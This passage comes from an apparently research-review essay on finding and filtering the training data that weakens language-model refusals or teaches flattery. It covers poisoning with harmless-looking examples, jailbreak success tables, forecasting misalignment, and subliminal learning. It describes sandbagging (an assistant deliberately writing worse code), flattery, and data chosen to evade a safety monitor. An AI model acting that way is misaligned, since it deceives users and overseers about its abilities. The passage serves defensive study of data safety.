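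In Goodfire's later *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues tried to find such faults before training. They used the concepts a model computes while reading a preference dataset to predict what DPO would strengthen or weaken, and their predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in what the model then learned. They traced one loss of refusals to pairs in which a fictional setting excused a harmful request. Training on a corrected dataset restored the refusals without losing the gains in ability. But for two other faults, invented web links and flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions, identifying the responsible data was evidently enough for only a partial fix.

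### Few examples or many

The two sets of results are compatible if some behaviours come from a small, distinctive part of the data and others from nearly all of it. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each example pushes the model towards a behaviour by some amount, and the behaviour depends on the average push *T*. A filter removes a share *f* of the examples, and their average push is *k* times the overall average. The new average is

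*T* (1 − *f k*) / (1 − *f*).

Random removal has *k* = 1, and so leaves the behaviour unchanged, on average. If a filter removes the tenth of the data that pushes hardest towards the behaviour, and those examples push 1.2 times as hard as the average example, the behaviour weakens by only 2 per cent. If they push eight times as hard, it weakens by 78 per cent.

Replacing responses works differently from removing examples because the new responses can push against the behaviour. In the first case, if the replacements push against it five times as hard as the average example pushes towards it, the average push falls by 62 per cent instead of 2. This would explain how Google DeepMind could remove a habit by replacing the responses to certain prompts, even though dropping those prompts had no effect.

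For Xiao and Aranguri's data, the formula implies that the removed 8 per cent of pairs accounted for about two-thirds of the total push. It also predicts that swapping those pairs' labels would eliminate the behaviour, but it actually fell by 78 per cent. Real training isn't this linear, so the formula's estimates are only rough.

The type of data may matter too. A preference pair in which one response complies and the other refuses isolates the behaviour quite well, whereas a supervised example trains the model on content, tone, format and attitude at once.

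Most importantly, both studies had their success with refusal. Rosser and Lee could filter out examples that taught a model to refuse, and Xiao and Aranguri could filter out pairs that taught a model not to refuse. Base models don't refuse reliably, and examples of refusal are distinctive. The evidence for filtering is therefore strongest for refusal, and it would be risky to assume that the same filters work for political slant or flattery.

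*Follow the Gradient* adds evidence about resistance to harmful requests, using ordinary supervised data. The researchers removed 20 per cent of the Tülu 3 data, choosing examples at random, by a judge model's safety grades, or by how closely their gradients resembled those of unsafe responses. They trained four models on each version, with three seeds. The table shows the percentage success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string of text to a harmful request.

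| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge model | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2, 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The gradient filter beat random removal on all four models, by 2.7 to 15 points. It also did better against a second attack that steers the model toward bad behaviour over several turns. The judge model beat random removal by less than 2 points on three of the four models, so using it to choose which examples to remove added little at this budget.

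Removing more examples wasn't always better. On the smaller Llama model, the gradient filter worked best when it removed 20 per cent of examples, and removing 40 per cent was slightly worse than no filtering. The judge model worked best at 10 per cent, with a rate of 35 per cent, which rose to 43 per cent when it removed 40 per cent of examples. This is probably because both filters also delete useful safety examples. They removed at least a third of the examples from two subsets with many harmful requests, including some whose response was a plain refusal.

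### Can a reader identify the culprits?

Hand selection depends on people recognising harmful examples by reading them. A judge model identified the harmful examples in the financial mixture almost perfectly, but they are less obvious in most real cases.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict from a dataset what fine-tuning on it will do. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions. For each one, the forecaster is given a model, a dataset of 1,000 examples and a type of failure, such as deception or flattery, and estimates the probability that training will make the failure clearly more common. The researchers scored the forecasts with AUROC, the probability that a case in which the failure emerged received a higher forecast than one in which it did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

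Frontier models that read 100 of the examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Showing two strong models 200 or 350 examples instead did not help. The researchers' own system, which reached 0.80, uses one model to investigate the dataset and write a short report, and another to rate how consistently the data pushes towards each kind of misconduct. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common each failure was in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it.

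Reading the dataset contributed to that score, but it wasn't the largest contributor. A version that never saw the dataset still scored 0.74, higher than any frontier model scored by reading alone. Much of that 0.74 came from knowing which failures are common in general, which can't distinguish a safe dataset from a dangerous one. When Chen and colleagues compared datasets on the same type of failure, reading raised the score from 0.70 to 0.80. A model can therefore extract useful information from the text, but it seems to be poor at turning that information into a forecast unaided.

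These scores are for whole datasets, and picking out individual examples was harder. The researchers mixed 500 harmless examples with 250 examples of flattering business advice and 250 of "sandbagging", in which the assistant deliberately writes worse code than it could. A classifier without the forecasting signals caught 2 per cent of the sandbagging examples. A more neutral prompt raised this to 9 per cent, and the forecasting signals raised it to 21 per cent. The test was hard because the researchers had selected examples that evaded a safety monitor. An experienced programmer might do better, but the study did not test people.

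#### The filter against random deletion

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Their system removed 244 conversations, and they compared the result with removing 244 at random. The figures are the percentage points by which fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned choices on multiple-choice questions.

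| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter worked better than random deletion on two models and worse on GPT-4.1, where a second, independent run of the filter gave the same ordering. On a fourth model, all the effects were too small to compare. On the smallest model, deleting random conversations doubled the misalignment, which is hard to explain except by chance differences between subsets or training runs. Chance effects that large would make any of these gaps hard to trust.

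The changes are also small. The researchers regard a shift of about half a point as too little to matter in practice, and only the gain on the Qwen model is clearly larger than that. In a test with 1,500 simulated conversations per version, filtering did not measurably improve GPT-4.1's behaviour. There was probably little harmful data to remove. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the UltraChat data with flattering advice, the filter reduced the added misalignment by 26 per cent on one model and 59 per cent on another, compared with no filtering.

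#### Examples that look harmless

*Follow the Gradient* notes that some harmless-looking examples weaken a model's safety far more than random ones do. Filters that judge an example by its content are poorly suited to finding them. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 assistant on 100 damaging examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries. In one version the damaging examples were openly harmful, and in the other they contained nothing obviously wrong. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

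| Filter | Openly harmful examples | Harmless-looking examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 75 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75 | 29 |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 7 | 53 |
| GradShield, based on gradients | 1 | 1 |

Llama Guard handled openly harmful examples well but did badly on those that weren't openly harmful, where its results also varied widely between runs. GradShield's score is a kind of influence score, so it doesn't depend on how the text looks. Hu and colleagues did not include random deletion, but it would have done very little here, since deleting 100 of the 1,100 examples at random would leave about 91 of the 100 damaging ones.

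### Traits with no visible trace

Subliminal learning is the extreme case. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The sequences contained no references to cats, yet a second model trained on them sometimes enthusiastically named the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Other researchers later showed it in a Gemma model.

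No expert could find the example causing the bad behaviour by reading such data, because each example is just a list of numbers. A developer can still check which model produced the data, and choosing examples by source worked in the less unusual cases studied by Google DeepMind and by Xiao and Aranguri.

It is unclear how often subliminal learning occurs in ordinary training. The usual demonstrations need a teacher and a student that began as the same model. Google DeepMind saw habits pass between two Gemini models with different starting weights, and takes this as evidence that something other than subliminal learning was the cause. The 2026 paper's title also attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, so the effect may be weaker when a developer trains all of a model's weights. Rosser and Lee also used LoRA, so their results could have the same limitation.

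Experts may be able to spot signals that filters miss. A researcher who had worked on phantom transfer, a similar effect, told Rosser and Lee that a model could learn to favour Catholicism even after a filter had removed every example that seemed to encourage it. One of the two suspected that the remaining text still leaned slightly towards Catholicism and that an expert on the subject would notice. This would be easy to test by asking experts to separate those examples from neutral ones.
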